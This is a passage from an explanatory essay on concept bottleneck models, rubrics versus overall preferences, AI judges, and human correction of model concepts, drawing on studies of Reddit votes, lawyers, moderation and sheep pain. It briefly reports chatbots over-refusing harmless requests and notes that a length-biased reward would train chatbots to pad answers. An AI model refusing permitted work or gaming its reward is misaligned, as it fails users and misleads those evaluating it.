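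Votes on the discussion site Reddit are a cruder record of overall preference, but people cast them unprompted. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) predicted which of two comments got more net votes in 45 communities. They used 19 attributes, nine about style, such as politeness and sarcasm, and ten about values, such as tradition and achievement. To build a detector for each attribute, they had a large language model rewrite comments to vary that attribute, for example by making them more or less formal, while keeping their meaning. They then trained a small model to tell the versions apart.

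A model without attributes predicted 83.7% of the votes correctly. Adding the 19 scores raised this to 84.0%, and adding the detectors' internal values instead raised it to 84.9%. All these models take the comment itself as input, so none is a bottleneck. Scores for attributes such as sarcasm therefore add almost nothing that a model couldn't already get from the text, but the detectors' internal values contain useful information that the scores leave out. How well the 19 scores would predict votes alone is unknown.

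Some communities showed larger gains than the averages suggest. In one devoted to humour, the style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. The communities also differed in what they rewarded. Longer comments did slightly better in a forum where historians answer questions (correlation 0.12) and slightly worse in one for animated images (−0.06). This is the kind of reversal Dancy describes, and a single weight for length across all of Reddit would be wrong for one of the two communities.

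### Lawyers judging legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to scoring by criteria. In the study, 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged AI-written answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a clause in a warrant agreement. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for required elements and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

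Nobody knows the true quality of a legal memo, so the researchers tried to set it in advance by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. The instruction set the same level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. Each lawyer alternated between scoring one task's three answers with the rubric and comparing the next task's three answers in pairs, choosing the better one each time. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

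| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap is much larger in the first row than in the second, where a single lawyer's preference was only moderately more reliable than a rubric score. Pooling accounts for much of this difference. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 preferences on average. If each preference is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time. The first row is therefore more relevant to a platform that asks 17 people about every case, and the second to one that asks a single moderator.

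It's less clear what the lawyers were detecting. The longer answer was meant to be the better one in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have beaten every lawyer in the study.

The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons, and now they won 43.7%. To interpret the change, the researchers assume that length helped the excellent answers before as much as it hurt them afterwards:

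before = 50% + Q + L, after = 50% + Q − L.

L is then 13.3 points and Q, everything other than length, is 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. The remaining gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of answers and longer answers may also get higher rubric scores. Some of L may also reflect real quality, since a longer memo can cover more of the client's problem.

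The rubrics did badly because, in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the better and worse answers got the same points. For example, a criterion that gives a point for stating a filing deadline can't separate two answers that both state it. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that most concerned completeness, while far fewer concerned matters such as nuance. In CBM terms, the list of criteria was incomplete for matching overall preference. A rubric with a criterion for depth of analysis might have done better, although grading it would need more of the lawyer's own judgment.

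The most experienced lawyers gained least from giving overall preferences instead of rubric scores. Among those with at least 20 years in practice, preferences matched the intended order 55.7% of the time and rubric scores 50.6%, a gap of 5 points compared with 13 for the whole group. The researchers suggest that legal work has qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but can't easily list, but if so, the most experienced should have gained most. With only seven such lawyers, the result is weak evidence against McDowell's account of expertise. It fits better with the idea that comparing two answers is easier than giving one answer a number.

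The two methods differ in two ways at once, which is a problem for the whole design. The lawyers who gave preferences saw two answers side by side and judged each as a whole, while those who used rubrics scored one answer at a time by criteria.

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | NVIDIA's helpfulness ratings | NVIDIA's preferences; the lawyers' preferences |
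| Separate criteria | NVIDIA's five ratings; the lawyers' rubric scores | Concept labels for the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model |

To measure the effect of splitting a judgment into criteria, we have to keep the format the same, either scoring answers individually or comparing them in pairs. NVIDIA's data allow this for individual scoring, where five ratings did about as well as one. JudgmentBench changes both things at once, because it compares scoring individual answers by criteria with choosing the better of two answers overall. To separate the two effects, the same lawyers would also have to give each answer a single overall mark and compare pairs of answers one criterion at a time.

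The intended order is also a questionable standard, because it records only what the researchers asked a language model to write. If an "intermediate" answer was actually the better one, a lawyer who chose it would be marked wrong. GPT-5.4, used as a check, picked the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good over the intermediate in 67. The researchers kept the levels close together so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. So 66.9% may be nearer to the best possible result than it looks.

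Giving preferences took about 40% as long as scoring with rubrics, which matters when a lawyer's hour costs up to $1,000. Some of the speed may come from relying on the length of the answers. Rubric scores also record which requirements an answer met, and the researchers recommend keeping rubrics where someone needs that record.

### Rules and checklists as rewards

Developers who train chatbots often have a different aim from matching people's preferences. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, described by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, are meant to enforce a written policy on how a chatbot should handle risky requests. The policy names three types of response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for cases such as self-harm, and full compliance. A language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each of a list of propositions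 is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The total reward is

R = R_rm + Σ wᵢ φᵢ,

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φᵢ are about 20 features based on the propositions, and the wᵢ are their weights.

Some of the features are products of probabilities, which makes them interaction terms. For example, an ideal refusal must refuse without being judgmental. If the probabilities for "refuses" and "judgmental" are 0.95 and 0.10, the value for "ideal" is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, before rescaling. The features and weights also depend on which type of response the policy requires. Saying "I can't help with that" is ideal after one request and unacceptable after another, so the same feature can count for or against a response, as in Dancy's examples. A written rule determines which way it counts, whereas ArmoRM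 leaves the choice of weights to a neural network.

R_rm is a side channel, so the reward isn't a strict bottleneck. A very high helpfulness score could outweigh a broken rule, so the developers have to choose weights large enough to prevent that.

On a measure that balances safety against usefulness, chatbots trained with the rules scored 97.1, those trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and those trained on human feedback about safety scored 91.7. The last group did worst mainly because the feedback made them refuse harmless requests. Mu and colleagues also found that some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. Since the policy was the standard here, agreement with the annotators' overall preferences was the wrong target.

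The method depends heavily on the model that checks the propositions. The smallest one the researchers tried was right 44% of the time. The largest reached 94%, after the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the questions to fit them. Even then, errors add up across propositions, as they did with the Sudoku grid.

Rubrics and checklists have since become common as training rewards. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and conclude that splitting an instruction into items that can be checked one by one consistently beats a single score. Yang and colleagues cite two examples. Viswanathan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards. In medicine and science, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubric rewards did better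 than a judge's overall rating of each answer.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the lawyers' results. An instruction such as "explain inflation to a ten-year-old in under 200 words, without mentioning banks" contains nearly all the criteria needed to judge whether the chatbot obeyed it. Medical and scientific questions often have a reference answer that someone can use to write a rubric. A legal strategy memo usually has neither built-in criteria nor a reference answer. The survey also mentions research in which fixed rubrics did not approximate complicated reward functions well.

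A training reward also has to remain a good measure of quality as the chatbot is trained to increase it. If developers had trained a reward model on the lawyers' preferences, it would probably have learned to reward length, and the chatbot would have written longer answers whether or not they contained the analysis. A rubric with a limited number of points for specific content rewards padding less. It may therefore be a worse measure of today's answers and still produce better ones after training. None of the work just described compares rubrics and preferences both as measures and as rewards on the same professional tasks, though the lawyers' data would make that possible.

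### When an AI applies the rubric

In most of these systems a language model does the scoring, so the criteria are useful only to the extent that the model interprets them correctly. Developers often use several language models as judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. If the judges disagree, an obvious remedy is to make the rubric clearer.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested that remedy with five AI judges. They split each rubric into smaller criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had a language model rewrite them. As a control, the model also rewrote an equal number of other criteria. On news summaries, clarifying the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the control edits produced almost none of that gain. But the judges' agreement with human experts did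 not improve. It changed by −0.007, which could easily be chance. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

The rewriting used no human judgments, so the judges could agree on a reading of a criterion that differed from the experts'. Moderators face a similar risk when they clarify a policy by looking only at where they disagree. Han and Kim mention another method that drops the disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. That method did raise agreement with human labels on the lawyers' dataset, so dropping a vague criterion may do less harm than keeping it.

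AI judges can also make the same mistake on a criterion that looks clear. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five AI judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation for each type of judge pair.

| Criterion | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
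| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up claims | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well. On the checkable criterion, they agreed with people 88% as well. Dividing a verdict into criteria therefore helps most when the criteria are questions with verifiable answers. If a criterion is itself a matter of judgment, dividing the verdict doesn't remove the disagreement between people and the model.

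More judges wouldn't solve this, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. The formula for adding up features in Dawes's argument also applies to judges. For acceptable language, the average of five AI judges should have a correlation of about 0.30 with a single person's ratings. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise the correlation toward a limit of 0.207 / √0.356, or 0.35. If the judges were people instead, the limit would be √0.357, or 0.60.

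A judge can write a new rubric for each task instead of using a fixed one. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three AI judges first state what an expert would know about the task and which biases might affect their scores, then write criteria and apply them. The correlation between judges was 0.22 higher than with a standard checklist for educational writing and 0.27 higher for academic writing, but 0.06 lower for literature. The researchers think informed judges can converge on teaching and scholarship because these have shared standards, while judges of a horror story can reasonably want different things from it.

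That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A fall of 0.06 is small, and the gains in two fields are hard to reconcile with the overall result, in which the correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. The study also had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were closer to people's judgments. Its firmest finding may be that the form of a rubric affects agreement. The judges agreed more than twice as much when they wrote their own criteria under the same five headings, such as style and structure, as when each wrote its rubric independently. However, sharing a scoring sheet produces some agreement whatever the judges' opinions of the text.

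Lower agreement between judges can be an improvement. In one example, the judges scored an investor pitch for a Chinese company that would sell after-school tutoring for profit, which China banned in 2021. With the standard checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising its layout and confident projections. When the judges had to write down the relevant knowledge first, Gemini's score stayed at 9.9, Claude's fell to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. The judges disagreed more because two of them now took the ban into account.

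## Whether correcting concepts helps in practice

If an AI judge misreads one criterion, a person can in principle correct it and recompute the total. The ability to make such corrections is also the main practical attraction of a CBM. In the simulation by Koh and colleagues, correcting two x-ray features cut the error by about a quarter, but a program made the corrections by copying the right values from the dataset. A doctor or moderator has to decide which values to check, and may correct them wrongly or not check at all.

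### Choosing which concept to check

The bird model has 112 concepts, and nobody will check them all for every photograph. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed scoring each unchecked concept by

α × uncertainty + β × expected effect − γ × cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted value, and the expected effect is an estimate of how much the answer would change the decision. A person answers the highest-scoring question, the model recomputes its decision, and the program rescores the remaining concepts. This repeats until the budget runs out. The researchers choose the three weights using a small set of extra examples.

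The moderation model with the score −2 + 4 × insult − 4 × banter + 5 × threat gave "Nice parking, you absolute clown" a 0.74 probability of breaking the rules. In the table, the expected effect is the average change in that probability.

| Concept | Predicted value | Uncertainty in bits | Probability if absent | Probability if present | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
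| Friendly banter | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Threat | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The moderator should check banter first on either measure, but the two measures can disagree. A concept with a predicted value of 0.5 and a weight close to zero would be the most uncertain on the list, even though no answer to it could change the decision.

For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and assigned each question a cost of 1, 3 or 10, because anyone can see a support device but some findings need a radiologist. They report gains of 5% to 10% over competing methods after only five questions. An idealised method that looked up which answer would help most did much better, so there is room for improvement.

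Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several such criteria. Halving the error on birds took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. The advantage was smaller when each correction covered a whole group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, with 7 groups needed instead of 11. Estimating the expected effect of correcting each concept requires running the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the birds, which still costs far less than an expert's time.

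Further checking can also add as much work as it saves. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on blurry images of Sudoku grids and required the model to be right on 99% of the grids it settled. A standard CBM could settle 59% of them without help. When a person checked up to three of the 27 conditions on each remaining grid, the share rose to 71%, or 67% after subtracting the work of checking. Checking all 27 conditions raised the share to 89%, but it was still 67% after subtracting the work.

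These criteria rate one concept at a time, but a concept's importance may depend on other concepts. Banter, for example, matters only if there is an insult. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore rank small combinations of concepts. They round each concept to yes or no and train a few shallow decision trees to reproduce the label predictor's scores. Each tree adds an amount to the score of each possible answer, and these amounts depend on at most three concepts. For a given case, the person first checks the concepts that determined the amounts in the tree where they differ most between answers.

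The trees lowered accuracy on birds from 79.8% to 75.9% before any correction, but the tree model overtook the linear one once a simulated user checked three combinations. The method also worked on text. One restaurant review praised the food and service and complained mildly about loud music. The reviewer gave four stars, but the model predicted five, partly because it wrongly detected the concept "customer expectations". The trees put that concept in the first combination to check, and a single correction fixed the rating.

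For the text experiments, three doctoral students labelled the concepts only in examples the model had got wrong. The test therefore measures how many mistakes the corrections fixed, but it cannot detect correct answers that corrections might have made wrong.

### When the person is unsure or wrong

Chauhan and colleagues illustrate their method with a bird whose wings are closed. A fixed list of questions starts with the bill and wing colour, which the model can already detect, while their method selects wing shape. This is sensible if the person answering has the bird in front of them, but someone with only the photograph can't see the wing shape either. The simulation had an answer because its labels describe the species, not the photograph. Choosing the concept with the most uncertain prediction may often mean choosing the one that people find hardest too.

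In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let 89 people express doubt by assigning probabilities to the possible colours, shapes and patterns of two birds each, which produced 4,984 sets of answers. About half of the photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but people tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. Some of their answers corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a right prediction wrong.

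Models trained only on definite labels made poor use of uncertain answers. In simulations with chest x-rays and handwritten digits, the benefit of corrections fell sharply as the answers became less certain. Training on uncertain labels helped up to a point, but didn't solve the problem for the bird descriptions.

When a person says a concept is "probably" present, the software has to turn that word into a number for the label predictor. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" on the original bird labels, and the choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. In the parking example, suppose a moderator says the comment might be banter. If the software enters 0.4, the probability of a violation is 0.56 and the model flags the comment, but entering 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.46 and the comment stays up.

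Confident mistakes also lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and also had a language model correct concepts based on the image. The table shows the accuracy of a standard CBM on their fictional robots.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Always right | Right 80% of the time | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
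| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The fallible expert helped most by correcting a single concept, probably because the first correction usually replaces a guess, while later ones replace predictions that were already more than 80% reliable.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers on knees alone, the benefits switched too. A moderator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be. Someone who reliably recognises threats but can't recognise banter is no help if the model also can't recognise banter.

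### Asking only when the person is likely to know better

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recognise when it is worth asking a person. The model can answer or hand the question to a person for each concept and for the final decision. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, whoever gives it, and each handover adds a penalty of λ.

Let m be the chance that the model is right and h the chance that the person is. The expected cost is 1 − m if the model answers and λ + 1 − h if the person does, so handing over pays when

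h − m > λ.

If the model is 70% likely to be right, the person 90%, and λ is 0.1, the person should answer. If the person is only 75% likely to be right, the model should.

The researchers tested this with recorded and simulated answers instead of people working with the system. For birds, they drew the person's concept answers from the original annotators' recorded doubts. Handing concepts to the person then had no advantage over handing over only the final decision, which they assumed the person always got right. In one example, the system handed over five concepts for a sparrow, and the answers corrected the predicted species. But grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was barely visible, and not all five answers were correct.

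Handing over the final decision also helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. In one set of small photographs, the concepts were not enough to distinguish a deer from a cat. With λ at 0, the system reached 98.4% accuracy while the model still made 82% of the final decisions. With λ at 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%. A moderation model without the concept "banter" could similarly send doubtful insults to a moderator, but the moderator would judge those comments holistically.

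### Two experiments with 705 people

The best evidence about real users comes from two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four levels of support: no help, the model's decision alone, the decision with its concepts, or the decision with concepts they could click on or off to update it. Each model had six concepts. The email concepts described tone and purpose, such as time pressure, an "operational tone" or a request for a reply, and the bird concepts described visible features, such as a striped chest or a white throat. Everyone judged ten items without being told whether their answers were right.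 The model was right on eight of the ten.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Decision only | 81% | 79% |
| Decision and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Decision and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the decision alone was not. But the versions with concepts weren't significantly better than the decision alone. Someone who always agreed with the model would have scored 80%, only three points less than the people who could edit concepts.

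Fixed concepts seem to have helped people notice the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its decision. The overall difference is small because the model was wrong on only a fifth of the items. The result is fragile, since the model misjudged only six emails in the pool and the p-value was 0.047.

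Editing the email concepts brought no measurable gain. People were right 82% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 83% when they changed none. They were more likely to change concepts that differed from the dataset's labels (22%) than concepts that matched (9%). But the labels are a weak standard, because language models produced them. When two of the researchers labelled the experiment's emails themselves, they initially agreed on 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the sparrows.

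Even perfect corrections would also have raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, because the remaining errors came mostly from the six-concept list and the rule for combining the concepts. On the 1,000 test emails, the model was right 92.3% of the time with its own concept values and 93% with the dataset's. A developer can compare these two accuracies before recruiting any users.

The sparrow results look more favorable to editing. People were right 88% of the time when they edited something and 79% of the time when they didn't. They changed only 33% of the wrongly detected concepts, but they also changed only 5% of the correct ones.

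About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Excluding those 30 raises accuracy in the sparrow group that could edit from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than in the group that saw only the decision (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that users have to interact with the concepts to get the full benefit.

That comparison is unfair because it removes people who may have been less careful from one group but not the other. The figures imply that the 30 scored about 78%, close to the 79% scored by people who saw no concepts. They may have missed a useful tool, or they may have been less interested in the task. The researchers acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains everything, since dropping the non-editors made no comparable difference with emails. However, effort may matter more when studying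 an unfamiliar bird than when reading an ordinary email.

Comparing judgments with and without edits has a similar weakness. The statistical analysis accounts for differences in people's skill and in how hard each bird is to identify, but people may also edit when a feature is clear to them, and they would probably have judged those birds correctly anyway. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids both problems, and in that comparison the ability to edit added one point on sparrows and nothing on emails. To measure the effect of editing itself, researchers could ask a random half of the users to check every concept before answering.

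Wrong concepts may also make people distrust a correct decision. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who couldn't edit the concepts tended to follow the model's correct decisions less often as the number of visible concept errors rose. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and no bird had more than two errors. If the difference holds up, letting people correct a wrong concept has some use even when the correction doesn't change the decision.

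### Doctors and card players

Smaller studies have found similar results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) showed each of 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology ten photographs of melanomas and harmless growths. The model was right on 70% of the photographs. The seven participants who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's decision.

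In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a CBM. Of the 52 who could edit its concepts, 23 did. They agreed with the model in 87% of the games where they edited something, compared with 77% of other games, but editing did not significantly improve accuracy. With the less accurate of two models, people who edited made the right move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not. With the more accurate model, editors did slightly worse, at 84% compared with 87%. Each group had only 13 people before the researchers split it into editors and non-editors, so either difference could be due to chance.

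People's edits often made the concepts more accurate but not the model's decision. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that people and the model relied on different concepts. For example, a player may correct the card that matters to her own strategy while the model's advice depends on a different card.

Bogani and colleagues criticise the design. Participants used sliders to correct concepts that can only be true or false, and neither study had a separate unaided group to compare with the supported participants. The dermatology study also had no group that saw the concepts without being able to edit them, so it can't show what editing added. The doctors' results therefore don't show whether a radiologist working with the model would outperform either alone, as Koh and colleagues hoped.

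Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier document recommendation system in which users' edits improved the accuracy of recommendations by 20% to 47%. Users of such a system are correcting a description of what they want to read, which they know better than anyone, whereas a doctor can be wrong about whether a growth is malignant.

### Correcting "demeaning"

The case of a moderator who corrects a concept such as "demeaning" is less clear than that of the reader or the doctor. The experiments apply to it only by inference, because neither of Bogani and colleagues' tasks was normative. A sparrow belongs to one species or the other, and an email's sender either meant harm or didn't, even if people disagree about the email's tone.

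Suppose a moderation model removes any comment it scores above 0.5 for "demeaning", and it scores one comment 0.4. A moderator who thinks the comment should be removed sets the value to 1, and the model removes it. She may have noticed something about the comment that the encoder missed, or she may have already decided to remove it and changed the value to get that result. The edit looks the same either way, and an interface that updates the decision after every click makes it easy to keep editing until the model gives the desired decision.

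If the people who assigned the "demeaning" labels had the removal decision in mind, simulated corrections would look excellent, but they would not show whether a moderator can improve the model's decisions by checking facts.

Disagreement makes it even harder to say what counts as a correction. Suppose 13 out of 20 people find a certain kind of comment demeaning, and the platform takes the majority view as its standard. A moderator drawn from the same population will match the majority 65% of the time. If the encoder matches it 75% of the time, her corrections will on average make the concept less accurate, and the rule of Pugnana and colleagues would never ask her. But if the platform has given her the authority to decide, her judgment replaces the majority view as the standard, and the old labels can't show whether her edits are right.

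The two experiments are consistent with this worry but do not test it. Editing was associated with better judgments for striped chests but not for operational tone. However, the tasks also differed in how familiar they were, whether people looked at pictures or text, and how much a perfect correction could help.

A direct test could use posts that contain demeaning language but should stay up, such as one that quotes a demeaning remark to report it. One group of moderators would judge whether the post contains demeaning language without seeing the model's decision, and another would edit the same concept while watching the decision update. If the second group switched the concept off to keep the post up, they would be using it to control the decision rather than to describe the post. A developer could then add a concept for quotation, or let moderators overrule the decision directly without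 changing the concept.

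## What an auditor can learn from the concepts

Most people affected by a model's decisions never get to edit its concepts. They depend on an outside auditor, such as a regulator or a court's expert, to find out why a comment was removed. A CBM lets the auditor check which features can affect a decision, how much weight each one carries, whether cases with the same features get the same decision, and how changing one feature would change the decision.

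Suppose a platform removes this comment from a local forum: "Only a fool would let the mosque committee run a car park." Its model removes any comment that scores above 0. The comment and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Value for this comment | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrespectful | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Mentions a religion | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
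| Obscene language | 2 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Threat | 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Quotes another person | −3 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Starting score | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 0.4 |

The writer's name and age aren't on the list, so they can affect the decision only by influencing one of the five values. "Mentions a religion" is on the list, which is already a finding if the platform's rules allow people to discuss religion. The weights show how much it matters. A comment with none of the other features comes down once its value for "disrespectful" exceeds 0.75, or 0.50 if it mentions a religion. Setting the religion value to 0 lowers the score to −0.6, and the comment stays up. The same remark about the golf club's committee would also stay up if the encoder gave it the same value for "disrespectful".

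The auditor can also see how close the decision was. A change of 0.1 in "disrespectful" moves the score by 0.4, which is the whole margin. If that detector is often off by more than 0.1, the decision could easily have gone the other way.

With an opaque model, the auditor could still replace "mosque" with "golf club" and compare the two scores. But she would have to think of testing for religion first, and the result for one pair of comments might not hold for others. With a concept bottleneck model, she can see from the weights how religion affects the score of every comment, provided that the concept values mean what their names suggest.

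### Whether a concept comes from the right evidence

A concept detector can give the right answer while relying on the wrong part of an image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by covering parts of a photograph with a black patch and measuring how much each concept value changed. The value for "tail colour" should change when the patch covers a bird's tail, but not when it covers the head.

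In a standard CBM, covering the relevant part of the bird changed a concept's value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an irrelevant part. The model could predict the colour of a hidden tail from the head or body. A label-free CBM was no better, with changes of 0.053 and 0.052. The gap was larger for photographs of everyday objects (0.144 versus 0.095).

The bird labels explain part of the problem. Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority labels for its species, so if a bird's head reveals its species, it also reveals the recorded tail colour. Saralajew and colleagues compared models trained on such labels with models trained on labels for individual photographs. They measured whether a concept's activity lay closer to its own body part than to the parts for similar concepts, with 0.5 as chance level. Models trained on species labels scored 0.519, and those trained on individual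 labels scored 0.569. The improvement is small, especially since the test included only visible features that the model had detected correctly.

Whenever concepts tend to occur together, a detector can do well without looking at its own concept. Raman and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose a model detects some other concepts perfectly, and s of their values each predict the concept in question with an error of at most α. If each of these cues occurs in at least a share β of cases, a detector that uses only the cues can keep its error to

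α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that no cue is present, assuming the cues occur independently. With six cues, α = 3% and β = 40%, the error is below 8%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal that the detector ignores its own concept.

In artificial pictures where one shape gave no clue about another, covering a concept's own shape moved its value by 0.500, while covering a different shape moved it by only 0.052. Varied training examples therefore seem to help. But even in these pictures, changes to irrelevant pixels could switch a concept from absent to present if they were chosen to fool the detector.

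Some newer image models show where in the image they detected a concept. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes one that draws a map for each concept and another that works from separate regions of the image. When auditing a model that classifies comments, an auditor can delete the word "fool" and check whether the "disrespectful" score falls. If the score stays at 0.60, the detector is probably responding to the topic or the writer's style.

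### What concept accuracy can hide

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) describes a CBM that grades pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. The model predicts eight concepts from a clinical scale, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye, and a linear label predictor grades pain from those concepts alone. Its concept accuracy was 0.801, lower than the 0.869 it would have scored by always predicting the most common state of each part of the face. That baseline is high because most of the sheep were not in pain.

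The paper argues that the pooled figure understates the model's performance, because the model finds rare signs of pain far more often than their frequency would suggest. For example, it recognised 53% of the rotated ears, although only 9% of ears were rotated. The paper recommends reporting results for each concept. Grouping its counts by part of the face shows which parts account for the shortfall.

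| Part of the face | Labelled examples | Always naming the commonest state | CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ears | 876 | 87% | 91% |
| Eyes | 733 | 86% | 92% |
| Nose | 332 | 89% | 26% |
| All | 1,941 | 87% | 80% |

The ear and eye detectors are useful, but the nose detector is much worse than a fixed guess. An auditor who saw only the pooled figure would trust the nose detector too much and the ear detector too little.

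The weights contain a second warning about the nose. A muzzle stretched into a long V is the scale's most severe nose sign, but the label predictor treats it as the strongest evidence of no pain. Someone who knows sheep could notice this odd weight without seeing any photographs. The sign occurs only once in the dataset, but in 12 images that the researchers examined, the model reported it for 6 of the 11 noses, all of them relaxed. It had apparently learned some other cue that is common in healthy sheep.

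The values for each part of the face add up to 1, so adding the same amount to all the ear weights would not change how the model compares one ear state with another. Because only the differences between those weights are meaningful, the researchers centred the weights before interpreting them.

Changing a concept and seeing whether the decision changes is not a sufficient check either. When trained without concept labels, the same model graded pain as well as it did with them, but its concept accuracy dropped to 0.109. Its decisions still depended on eight numbers with clinical names, so it would have passed this test even though the names were wrong.

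The study also measured how much the bottleneck reduced performance. The CBM reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.609 for a network that offers no explanation. Results varied between test rounds by about as much as this difference, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Some of the CBM's performance came from sharing information between the parts of the face before scoring the concepts. Without this sharing, concept accuracy rose to 0.911, but kappa fell to 0.446. Much of that rise in accuracy must have come from the nose, since perfect ear and eye detectors alone could not account for it. A farmer who wants the nose score to describe the nose may therefore have to give up 0.16 of kappa instead of 0.09.

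### How many concepts a person can use

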